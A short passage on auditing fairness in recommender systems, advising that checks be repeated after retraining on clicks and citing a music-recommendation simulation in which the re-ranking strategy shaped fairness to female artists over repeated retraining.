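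The publisher should repeat the checks after the model has retrained on clicks from the new lists, because the effect of a re-ranking rule may grow or shrink over time. In a simulation of music recommendation, *It's Not You, It's Me* found that the re-ranking strategy had more effect on fairness to female artists over repeated retraining than how users chose from the recommendations.
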